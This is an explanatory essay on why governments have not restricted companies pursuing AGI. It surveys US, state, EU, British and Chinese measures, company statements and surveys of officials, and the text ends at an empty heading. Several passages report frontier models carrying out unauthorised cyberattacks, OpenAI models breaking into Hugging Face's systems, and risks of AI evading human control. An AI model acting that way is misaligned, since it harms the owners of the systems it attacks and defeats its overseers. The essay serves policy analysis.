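# Why governments have not restricted companies that say they are building AGI: candidate explanations and evidence

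## The puzzle, and what would count as explaining it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, say openly that they are working towards such AI, and some of their leaders say it could end human life. As far as the public record shows, no major government had banned this pursuit, capped it or required a licence for it by December 2026. Possible reasons include disbelief in what the companies say, lobbying, indifferent voters, fear of a rival state and legislatures too slow to act.

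### Gooen's question

Ozzie Gooen's *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?* is an early statement of the puzzle, written in December 2021 for the online forum of the effective altruism movement. Gooen warned that he had written it quickly and was no expert on government. He would expect a company to draw attention if it announced that it was building "a private nuclear arsenal" or software able to hack any computer on the planet. Yet companies were announcing plans to build AGI, he observed, and governments treated them like any other exciting AI business. He thought the cases comparable because a firm with a dominant lead in AGI might be able to break into weapons systems, talk some people into almost anything and sabotage everyone else's attempts to build it. The idea was not obscure, since the book *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller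 in 2014 and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had both talked about the subject in public.

Gooen had first asked the question on Facebook, and he reported three answers. One was that the companies were ridiculously overconfident. He replied that many people in his own movement gave them a real chance of succeeding within 10 to 50 years, based on a good deal of research, though he granted that most of the world was very sceptical. Another was that governments are incompetent. He thought this was true to an extent, but that official inattention can end quickly, particularly in the United States, so incompetence might explain only a temporary situation. The third was that AGI would arrive gradually and give no single company a dominant advantage. He replied more tentatively that he would hesitate to put more than 70% on one or a few companies gaining a serious lead, and global power with it, but he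 doubted that any company could be sure of building something so general without creating an international security problem.

In the comments under Gooen's post, Jackson Wagner raised a good objection to the arsenal comparison. He pointed to other grand corporate plans that governments had mostly ignored, such as settling Mars, replacing state currencies with crypto, and making fusion power too cheap to meter. If governments generally ignore such announcements, their inaction on AGI needs no special explanation. Another commenter, Taymon, replied that governments do take seriously the parts of those ventures that already exist. They care about SpaceX's ordinary business, and about crypto where it involves tax evasion or investor protection. On this view, governments give more weight to what companies can already do than to what they hope to do.

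An arsenal and AGI also differ in ways unrelated to how dangerous they are. Nobody doubts that warheads work, and consumers don't want them. A company with an AGI programme also sells a useful chatbot, so from the outside the programme looks like a chatbot business.

AI capabilities and political attention to AI have both grown since 2021. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) that solve complex problems independently and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. When a commenter asked Gooen what it would look like if the US government did mind companies trying to build AGI, he listed politicians discussing AGI in public, early legislation that named it, agency reports on possible scenarios, and intelligence staff asking many questions at AGI conferences. At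 least the first two have happened. AP reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, that several other AI bills are circulating in Congress, and that the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026.

In 2021, Haydn Belfield, whom Gooen singled out as someone who worked in the field, predicted that governments would pay more attention to the technology as it drew closer, as they had with nuclear energy and biotechnology. Governments now pay more attention, but so far they have not set binding limits on the aim of building AGI. Inattention was a natural explanation in 2021, but it cannot by itself explain the lack of limits in 2026. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the newer version of the puzzle to AP, saying that the companies are telling everyone, including governments,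 that if they succeed "there's a good chance that human life ends".

### What the companies say they are building

A declared AGI programme is a company's development effort whose publicly stated aim is AGI or superintelligence. OpenAI's is the clearest example. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said it would try to build it directly. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki gave three current goals for the company, including to "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" and to build an automated AI researcher. They wrote that by March 2028, AI systems working alongside OpenAI's staff might be doing a significant fraction of its research.

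Meta is aiming beyond AGI. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote on 30 July 2025, "Developing superintelligence is now in sight". In an August 2026 letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he described the company as "building personal superintelligence for everyone". Musk said in July 2023 that xAI's overarching goal was "to build a good AGI" (Fortune, 2023). When he merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026, he announced a mission that is less specific and harder for a regulator to act on, "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" (Fortune, 2026).

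Google DeepMind has aimed to build AGI since DeepMind was founded in 2010. Demis Hassabis told Fortune that the founders "wanted to be the first company to build artificial general intelligence". In August 2026, when he handed over daily management of the laboratory, he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand", according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that November that building AGI first was still the laboratory's "north star", according to Acento's Spanish account of the interview, *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*.

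Anthropic fits the definition less neatly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "Powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that Powerful AI is likely to arrive if the scaling laws, which link computing power to general capability, hold for only another year or two. Strictly, that is a forecast and not an aim, but Anthropic builds the models that it expects to reach that level, so excluding the company would be pedantic.

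Some of the people who say they are building AGI also warn about its dangers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it. According to AP, Amodei has since put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Musk spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction". Zuckerberg, however, says in the August letter that he is surprised so much talk among AI developers is "filled with doom", although he too lists keeping human control over superintelligence among the risks to address. So an official who doubts that these companies can do what they say, or suspects marketing, can find support inside the industry for worrying less.

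The definitions are loose, which matters when drafting a law. Kavukcuoglu says that AGI has no universally agreed definition, as reported in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. OpenAI's test is economic, so a system could pass it while failing at many things people do without pay. "Superintelligence" is no better defined. Fortune (2025) called it a vague term, typically used for AI that vastly surpasses people in virtually all domains, whereas AP applies it to models that exceed human-level intelligence. A ban using AP's definition would start restricting companies much earlier than one using Fortune's.

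### Five steps from promotion to prohibition

A government's options for dealing with a declared AGI programme can be roughly ranked by how much the company may still do without permission.

| Step | What the government does | What the company may still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Promotion | Funds AI development or clears obstacles from its path | Anything otherwise lawful, with help |
| 2. Voluntary commitments | Obtains promises that no law enforces | Anything otherwise lawful, at some risk to its reputation |
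| 3. Disclosure duties | Requires companies by law to publish safety plans, report incidents or submit to audit | Build and release any model, provided it reports |
| 4. Power to block or license | Can refuse, delay or withdraw a model, or demands permission in advance | Build or release what the government allows |
| 5. Caps or bans | Sets a limit that no developer may pass, or forbids the aim outright | Work below the limit |

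A government can be on several steps at once, and many are. For example, a state can subsidise data centres while requiring incident reports from the companies that use them. The puzzle is why governments have not taken steps 4 or 5 with AGI programmes as such, though some hold powers over particular models or releases that come close to step 4.

Amodei's essay shows what moving up the scale involves. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so Anthropic settled on step 3 and backed state transparency laws. He now wants step 4, modeled on the US aviation regulator. Outside examiners would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He adds that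 AI may soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, which might call for even tougher measures. This comparison, from the head of one of the companies in question, is close to Gooen's arsenal, but Amodei does not think it is time for such measures yet.

His proposed power covers deployment, so a company could presumably keep training and using a model that it is barred from selling. That is a large gap for an AGI programme, since OpenAI's automated researcher would work inside OpenAI. A government could control every product launch and still leave the pursuit of AGI largely unrestricted. Altman and Pachocki address that pursuit more directly when they call for an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed". Sanders's bill belongs on step 5.

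### How to test an explanation

Nearly every proposed explanation fits the fact that governments have not restricted these companies, so that fact alone is not enough to choose between them. We would expect no restrictions if officials disbelieved the companies, feared China, or depended on the industry's money.

An explanation is useful when it predicts that restriction will be more likely in one kind of country than in another, in 2026 than in 2021, or for one technology than for a similar one. It can also predict differences between officials within the same government. In the discussion of Gooen's post, David Manheim said the critical mistake was treating government as a single actor. He argued that the Defense Department may notice something alarming at an American company but may not respond publicly in ways that look like interference in domestic policy, and that the agencies that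 can write rules were busy with particular applications of AI. If he is right, the officials who know about a problem are often not the ones who could act on it.

Disbelief and rivalry lead to different predictions. If governments have not restricted AGI companies because officials do not believe in AGI, officials who come to believe in it should start to favour restriction. Countries with no AGI company should also be about as passive as the United States, because doubt does not depend on having one. If rivalry with other countries is the reason, the officials most convinced that AGI is near should be the keenest to fund and protect their own country's AGI companies, and countries without such companies should find restriction easier.

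Now suppose that a legislator says in a closed briefing that AGI is five years off and then votes against a licensing bill. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 60% of legislators would do this if rivalry were the main obstacle, and 10% if disbelief were. The observation then multiplies the odds of rivalry against disbelief by 60/10, or six, so someone who began at even odds should end at six to one, or about 86% for rivalry. If the figures were 60% and 50%, the same behaviour would barely change the odds, even though it fits the rivalry explanation just as well. It may also do nothing to distinguish rivalry from lobbying, since a legislator who owes the industry favours would vote the same way.

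The same caution applies to what officials say. According to AP, Trump resists anything that could hinder the AI industry because he regards it as critical for global competition and as an engine of the American stock market. Those are two different explanations, rivalry and economic dependence, and a politician whom donors had won over would have good reason to give both. Stated reasons are still evidence, but they are stronger evidence when officials repeat them in private or act on them to their own disadvantage, and weaker when the policy stays the same after the reason no longer applies.

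None of this settles whether governments have been right to hold back. A person who thinks AGI is a fantasy and a person who expects it to kill everyone can agree that lobbyists sank a particular bill. The terms can obscure this, because "capture" sounds like an accusation and "considered judgement" like a defence, yet either process can produce a good policy or a disastrous one. Gooen allowed that the sceptics might be correct but treated that as a separate discussion. He wanted to understand the gap between what the companies believed and how everyone else behaved.

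More than one explanation can be correct, because officials have different reasons and those reasons can combine. If disbelief and rivalry are each enough to stop a licensing law, removing disbelief alone will not produce one, and an observer might wrongly conclude that disbelief never mattered. It is more useful to ask, for each factor, how much more likely restriction would have been without it in a given country and year.

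## What governments have done so far

By December 2026, authorities in the United States, the European Union and China all had some way to keep a frontier model off the market. Britain still relied on companies to hand over their models for testing. None of the four is known to have a rule designed to stop a company from training a frontier model.

### Voluntary review in Washington

The main federal measure is *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It is mostly about cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out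 reading the order as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump called off the signing of that version, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

Officials finished the framework for these reviews by early August and have kept it secret. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but her source said that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside it. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose that a review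 took place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains. Twenty-eight groups, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, signed a September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asking Trump to publish the framework. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement with it.

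Nolan cites an Axios report that the framework would limit employees' access to a model during its review, a detail that matters particularly for AGI programmes. If "employees" means the company's own staff, the review would briefly interrupt internal use of the model. Most proposals for regulating AI have not covered internal use.

On paper, all this belongs on step 2, voluntary commitments, but Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that in practice it is closer to step 4. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. On 8 July Axios reported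 that the administration had cleared a broad release. Conner infers that Anthropic's treatment influenced OpenAI's decision to comply. His think tank is on the left, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also described a "de facto licensing regime". De Mooy argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that companies probably complied because they calculated that resisting would harm them more.

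Conner is probably right about releases, because a company that has just watched the government shut down a competitor's product will not treat a request as optional. So far, though, the government's power is narrow. The two known delays lasted 19 days and about two weeks, and the test for which models count is about hacking. The 30-day period is also tied to a release date, so it doesn't apply to a model that a company never plans to release.

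### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the title is misleading. The six leaders were Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

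The Accord describes four layers of control, which Townhall (2026) sets out in full:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work, and that the company fixes any problems.
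3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The promises cover training, unlike most of the laws below. But a company could keep them all and still train the most powerful model it can afford. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of generative AI, pointed out that the Accord contains nothing about the slower pace of development that Amodei had called for two weeks earlier.

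Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no law backs it. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, noted that there are no consequences for breaching it, according to Nautilus. Key terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" are undefined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is also no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. The signatories did accept that turning the measures into law over time might make sense.

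Townhall, a conservative outlet, defends this design by arguing that the market will enforce it, because a company that releases unsafe AI risks lawsuits, lost customers and angry investors. Companies already faced those risks before they signed the Accord. The Accord adds a public promise that journalists, and perhaps courts, can later compare with a company's conduct.

After a meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House announced that they had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on boards, saying only that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company that misses a deadline faces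 no penalty beyond embarrassment. Trump announced the administration's AI task force on 4 October. It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report should arrive around the end of January.

### Three state laws with fines

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose disclosure duties, step 3 on the scale, and a company that ignores them can be taken to court. California's *SB 53* (2025) came first. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A powerful model trained with less computing power would fall outside the definition.

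A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger.

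California's law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The legislators therefore considered loss of control, but they gave no official the power to stop a model that might cause it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation.

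Under the law, the attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own framework, so if a company published a promise to stop training at some danger threshold, that promise would become enforceable. But the company writes the framework itself and can change it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the act closer to California's law and adopted that law's thresholds, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's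 Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and in November the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

New York State has a provision that looks much like a licence. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of a required charge. The provision covers development itself, but it requires developers to file and pay and does not make the model's safety a condition. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state may take action against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how that would work.

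*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026. The audits start in 2028, and the penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An audit of this kind is useful for catching a company that ignores its own safety plan, but less useful against one that follows a bad plan.

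These fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers. Bad publicity is probably the stronger sanction. The California legislature acknowledged the limits of its approach, writing that it intended to create more transparency but that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. New York lawmakers used almost the same sentence in the amended text that the State Senate published.

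### The European Union's power over models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires disclosures and explicitly allows regulators to take a general-purpose model off the market. Its strictest rules for these models concern "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The preamble lists some dangers usually associated with AGI, including failures of human control and models that copy themselves or train other models. These duties have applied since August 2025 and are separate from the rules for high-risk uses of AI, which the EU has delayed.

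The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission is not known to have used this power against a frontier model, but this is weak evidence of reluctance because it has had the power for only four months.

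European regulators have much less say over training. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission can therefore keep a finished model from European customers, but it has no general authority to stop a company in California from building one or selling it elsewhere.

A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act partly addresses this. Companies that signed its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promised to develop, release or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Meta refused to sign. As with California's frameworks, each company sets its own criteria, so a developer that considers AGI worth a large risk may be able to set criteria that permit that risk.

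### Britain and China

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, Britain's new Labour government promised to seek legislation that would place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. It had published no bill by the end of 2025, and no such law appears to have passed since.

Britain has the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests frontier models before release if their developers agree. In 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic appears to have complied, and the institute did not receive the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that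 it still had early access to some of the most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But because the institute depends on developers' consent, it can lose access whenever a more powerful government objects.

China controls the launch of AI services more closely than the Western governments do, mainly because it wants to control the content they show the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to keep generated content in line with "core socialist values". Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, regulators test the model before they accept the registration, so registration works much like a licence to launch (step 4).

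The measures do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese laboratory can train a model and use it internally without registering it under these rules. No known Chinese rule treats AGI as an aim that needs limiting, and the Communist Party's leadership has encouraged it. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing AGI and, in the same sentence, to preventing risks. Chinese organisations, including DeepSeek, have declared AGI programmes of their own.

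### What each measure can stop

| Measure | Could it stop a training run? | Could it stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US order of June 2026 and its framework | No | Not formally, but one company has limited a launch at the government's request |
| US export controls | Not as used so far | Yes |
| White House Accord | No | No |
| California and Illinois laws | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only until the developer files and pays | Only until the developer files and pays |
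| EU AI Act | No | Yes, within the EU |
| British testing by consent | No | No |
| China's 2023 measures | No | Yes, for public services in mainland China |

Governments have taken some action on these companies. The US government has forced a leading developer to withdraw its best models, the European Commission can back a withdrawal request with a very large fine, and Chinese regulators can refuse a public launch. This record counts against explanations that predict governments would do nothing, such as the idea that officials ignore all grand corporate announcements.

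Governments' powers to stop an AI model mostly take effect when it reaches users, and the two governments that have used theirs did so over hacking or content. If OpenAI used its planned automated researcher only in-house, and the training had taken enough computing power, the company would have to send California a confidential risk summary every few months and register with New York. It would not need anyone's permission, even if the system were designing its own successor. Some members of Congress have noticed this gap, and a reworked version of one pending bill would require disclosures and audits for AI that helps build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

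The remaining question is therefore why governments have not claimed the authority to decide whether a company may build AGI, or how fast. This is narrower than Gooen's question.

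## Disbelief: officials who do not accept the claims

The simplest reason for a government not to claim authority over building AGI is that its officials don't believe a company can build it, or don't believe it would be dangerous. When Gooen first asked his question, one of the answers he heard was "The companies are overconfident." Officials can fail to accept the companies' claims in several ways, which lead to different behaviour.

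### Four states of mind

- An official may never have considered the claim. She has no position on AGI and says nothing about it. A single good briefing might change that, because she has no earlier view to give up.
- An official may think AGI impossible or a long way off. We would expect him to regulate what AI already does, such as producing deepfakes, and to regard a bill on superintelligence as a distraction. Better models should gradually change his mind.
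- An official may think AGI feasible but safe, at least in the right hands. He should want it sooner. News that AGI is close would make him keener to fund it, and only evidence that developers can lose control would make him favour restriction.
- An official may accept the danger but distrust the people who report it. She would look for evidence elsewhere, perhaps from a government laboratory, and be wary of any rule that the companies had requested. She might end up supporting a tougher rule than theirs, or none.

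*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that policymakers in Washington often think the companies have their AI under control, while people in the industry often say that regulation will fix the problem. It also cites an unnamed policy adviser who said in June 2025 that Congress, with some important exceptions, did not seem to believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. This is second-hand testimony from committed campaigners for a halt to superintelligence, but it is useful because it describes two different mistakes. Better chatbots might convince legislators who doubt that superintelligence is coming, but would probably reassure those who think it is under control.

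### Why a company's warning is weak evidence

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't check. A company's warning about its own technology is often cheap talk, so an official can reasonably discount it even without a settled view on AGI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official sees a 10% chance that a company's AGI programme is seriously dangerous. The company then publishes a warning. If she thinks it would do so 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, the warning multiplies her odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. She now puts the chance of serious danger at 50%.

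But saying that a product might end the world also makes it sound very powerful. Suppose the official thinks the company likes this kind of publicity, and would publish the same warning 80% of the time even if there were no danger, compared with 90% if there were. Her odds then rise by a factor of only 90/80, which moves her estimate of the danger from 10% to 11%. If she thinks the company would publish the warning equally often whether or not it were true, it should not change her estimate at all.

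A signal is more informative if sending it would be expensive for someone who didn't believe it. Delaying a release gives up revenue, so a company that wanted only publicity would rarely do it. If our official thinks a delay has a 40% chance of happening when the danger is real and a 10% chance when it isn't, seeing one raises her estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 31%.

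Resignations can be costly signals too. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). Someone who leaves a well-paid job over this probably means it. At a large company, though, a single resignation is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, each with a 1-in-5,000 chance of resigning in alarm over a year if there is no danger and a 1-in-1,000 chance if there is. The chance of at least one such resignation is then 63% without any danger and 99% with it, so learning that there was at least one should raise our official's probability of danger only from 10% to 15%. Learning that there were exactly five would raise it from 10% to about 86% if the five people decided independently.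 Several others spoke publicly about leaving AI companies after Coxon, but colleagues influence one another, so she should give these departures less weight than the same number of independent ones.

Costly signals are also limited because they mainly show sincerity. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he is worried, but it does much less to show that he is right.

The best example of a signal that influenced a government is probably Anthropic's decision in spring 2026 to limit its Mythos model to selected customers because it was so good at hacking. The Week's *AI*, a press round-up from that May, quotes a report in The Verge that Mythos "spooked the national security apparatus" and helped turn the White House towards reviewing models before release. The same report gives two other causes: foreign governments were writing their own rules, and David Sacks, the president's industry-friendly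 AI adviser, had left his post in March. A government can also test a model's hacking ability, so it is hard to know how much of the effect came from Anthropic's sacrifice and how much from what the model could do.

When the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for more government oversight in September 2026, President Trump treated the apparent cost to them as a reason for suspicion. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Financial Express reports that Vice President JD Vance said he felt a "bit weird" about AI companies begging for regulation. An appeal against the speaker's own interest should be unusually credible only if the listener thinks the cost is real, and someone who suspects the companies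 of wanting rules that favour them will not think so.

### What members of Congress have said

In early 2026 an amateur analyst spent a few hundred dollars trying to find out what every member of Congress thought about AI. The analyst had one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search for each member's public statements and another, GPT-4o, score how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they talked about competition with China.

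Roughly 20 members of Congress, under 4%, took AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members. Taking AGI seriously did not depend on party, although most of the members who worried most about human extinction were Democrats. Three of the most worried members had technical training: Bill Foster is a physicist, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying machine learning in his seventies.

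The analyst checked many of the quotes and some of the scores, and considered the scores reasonable but noisy. A bigger problem is that the method measures only what politicians say in public. A member with no quotes may never have thought about AGI, or may have thought about it a lot and decided that talking about it wins no votes. So the review shows roughly how few members had publicly committed themselves, but not how many disbelieved. It also predates Mythos and the AI hacking incidents of the summer.

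About a third of the members who did take AGI seriously were mainly concerned with beating China. Disbelief can't explain why someone like Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, doesn't push for restriction. He has said that humankind might have been better off without discovering the technology, but that there is now a race to win.

By April 2026, discussion of AI in Congress had become more anxious. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held that month with AI executives and academics. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone there thought the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the lawmakers "I don't think it's going to kill us", though he also wanted the government to fund safety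 research seriously. A legislator who hears experts disagree like this can remain undecided without being lazy or beholden to industry.

Other members at the roundtable had different concerns. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, feared disaster but said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican whom the review had counted among those who took AGI seriously, asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms. Neither Frost's pessimism nor Burlison's enthusiasm implies doubt about AI's power, though a few people at one meeting prove little about Congress.

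### What national security specialists expect

Much of the government's expertise on dangerous technology is outside Congress. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American specialists for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, including former under secretaries and retired generals. The respondents' median best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The survey defined AGI as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, which is more demanding than OpenAI's economic definition.

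They were also worried. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%, so they were much less alarmed than Coxon.

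About 34 people, or 31% of the full sample, put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept in exchange for AI leadership. They were 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. Respondents answered in ranges, and about nine of the 34 chose the same range for the risk and for their limit, so their risk estimates could be slightly under their limits. The other 25 or so put the risk clearly above their limits. Of all those asked how much risk was acceptable, 24% said they were too uncertain to set a limit.

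Some of the publicity overstated the findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability that respondents gave. According to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, which a median of 33% does not support.

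The participants are probably more worried than the average official. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, asked them to suggest others and paid each person $150. They acknowledge that this probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. However, the survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Institute for Security and Technology quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the summer's incidents would surely have influenced the results.

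The researchers sent 350 invitations. Even if everyone who didn't respond thought AGI was decades away, about a quarter of those invited would still expect it by 2035. This is enough to show that some people in the American security establishment take AGI seriously.

Many respondents thought their colleagues did not accept the companies' claims about AGI. One wrote that the national security enterprise "does not yet feel the AGI". Others described the cheap-talk problem without using the term, complaining that policymakers couldn't separate hype from technical reality, that the government couldn't test AI systems independently, and that companies manipulate the definition of AGI to attract investment.

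Most of these specialists expect AGI within a decade, but they are divided on how to balance speed and safety. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity questions, however, 93% wanted mandatory rules against cyber risks from AI.

### What happened when campaigners briefed lawmakers

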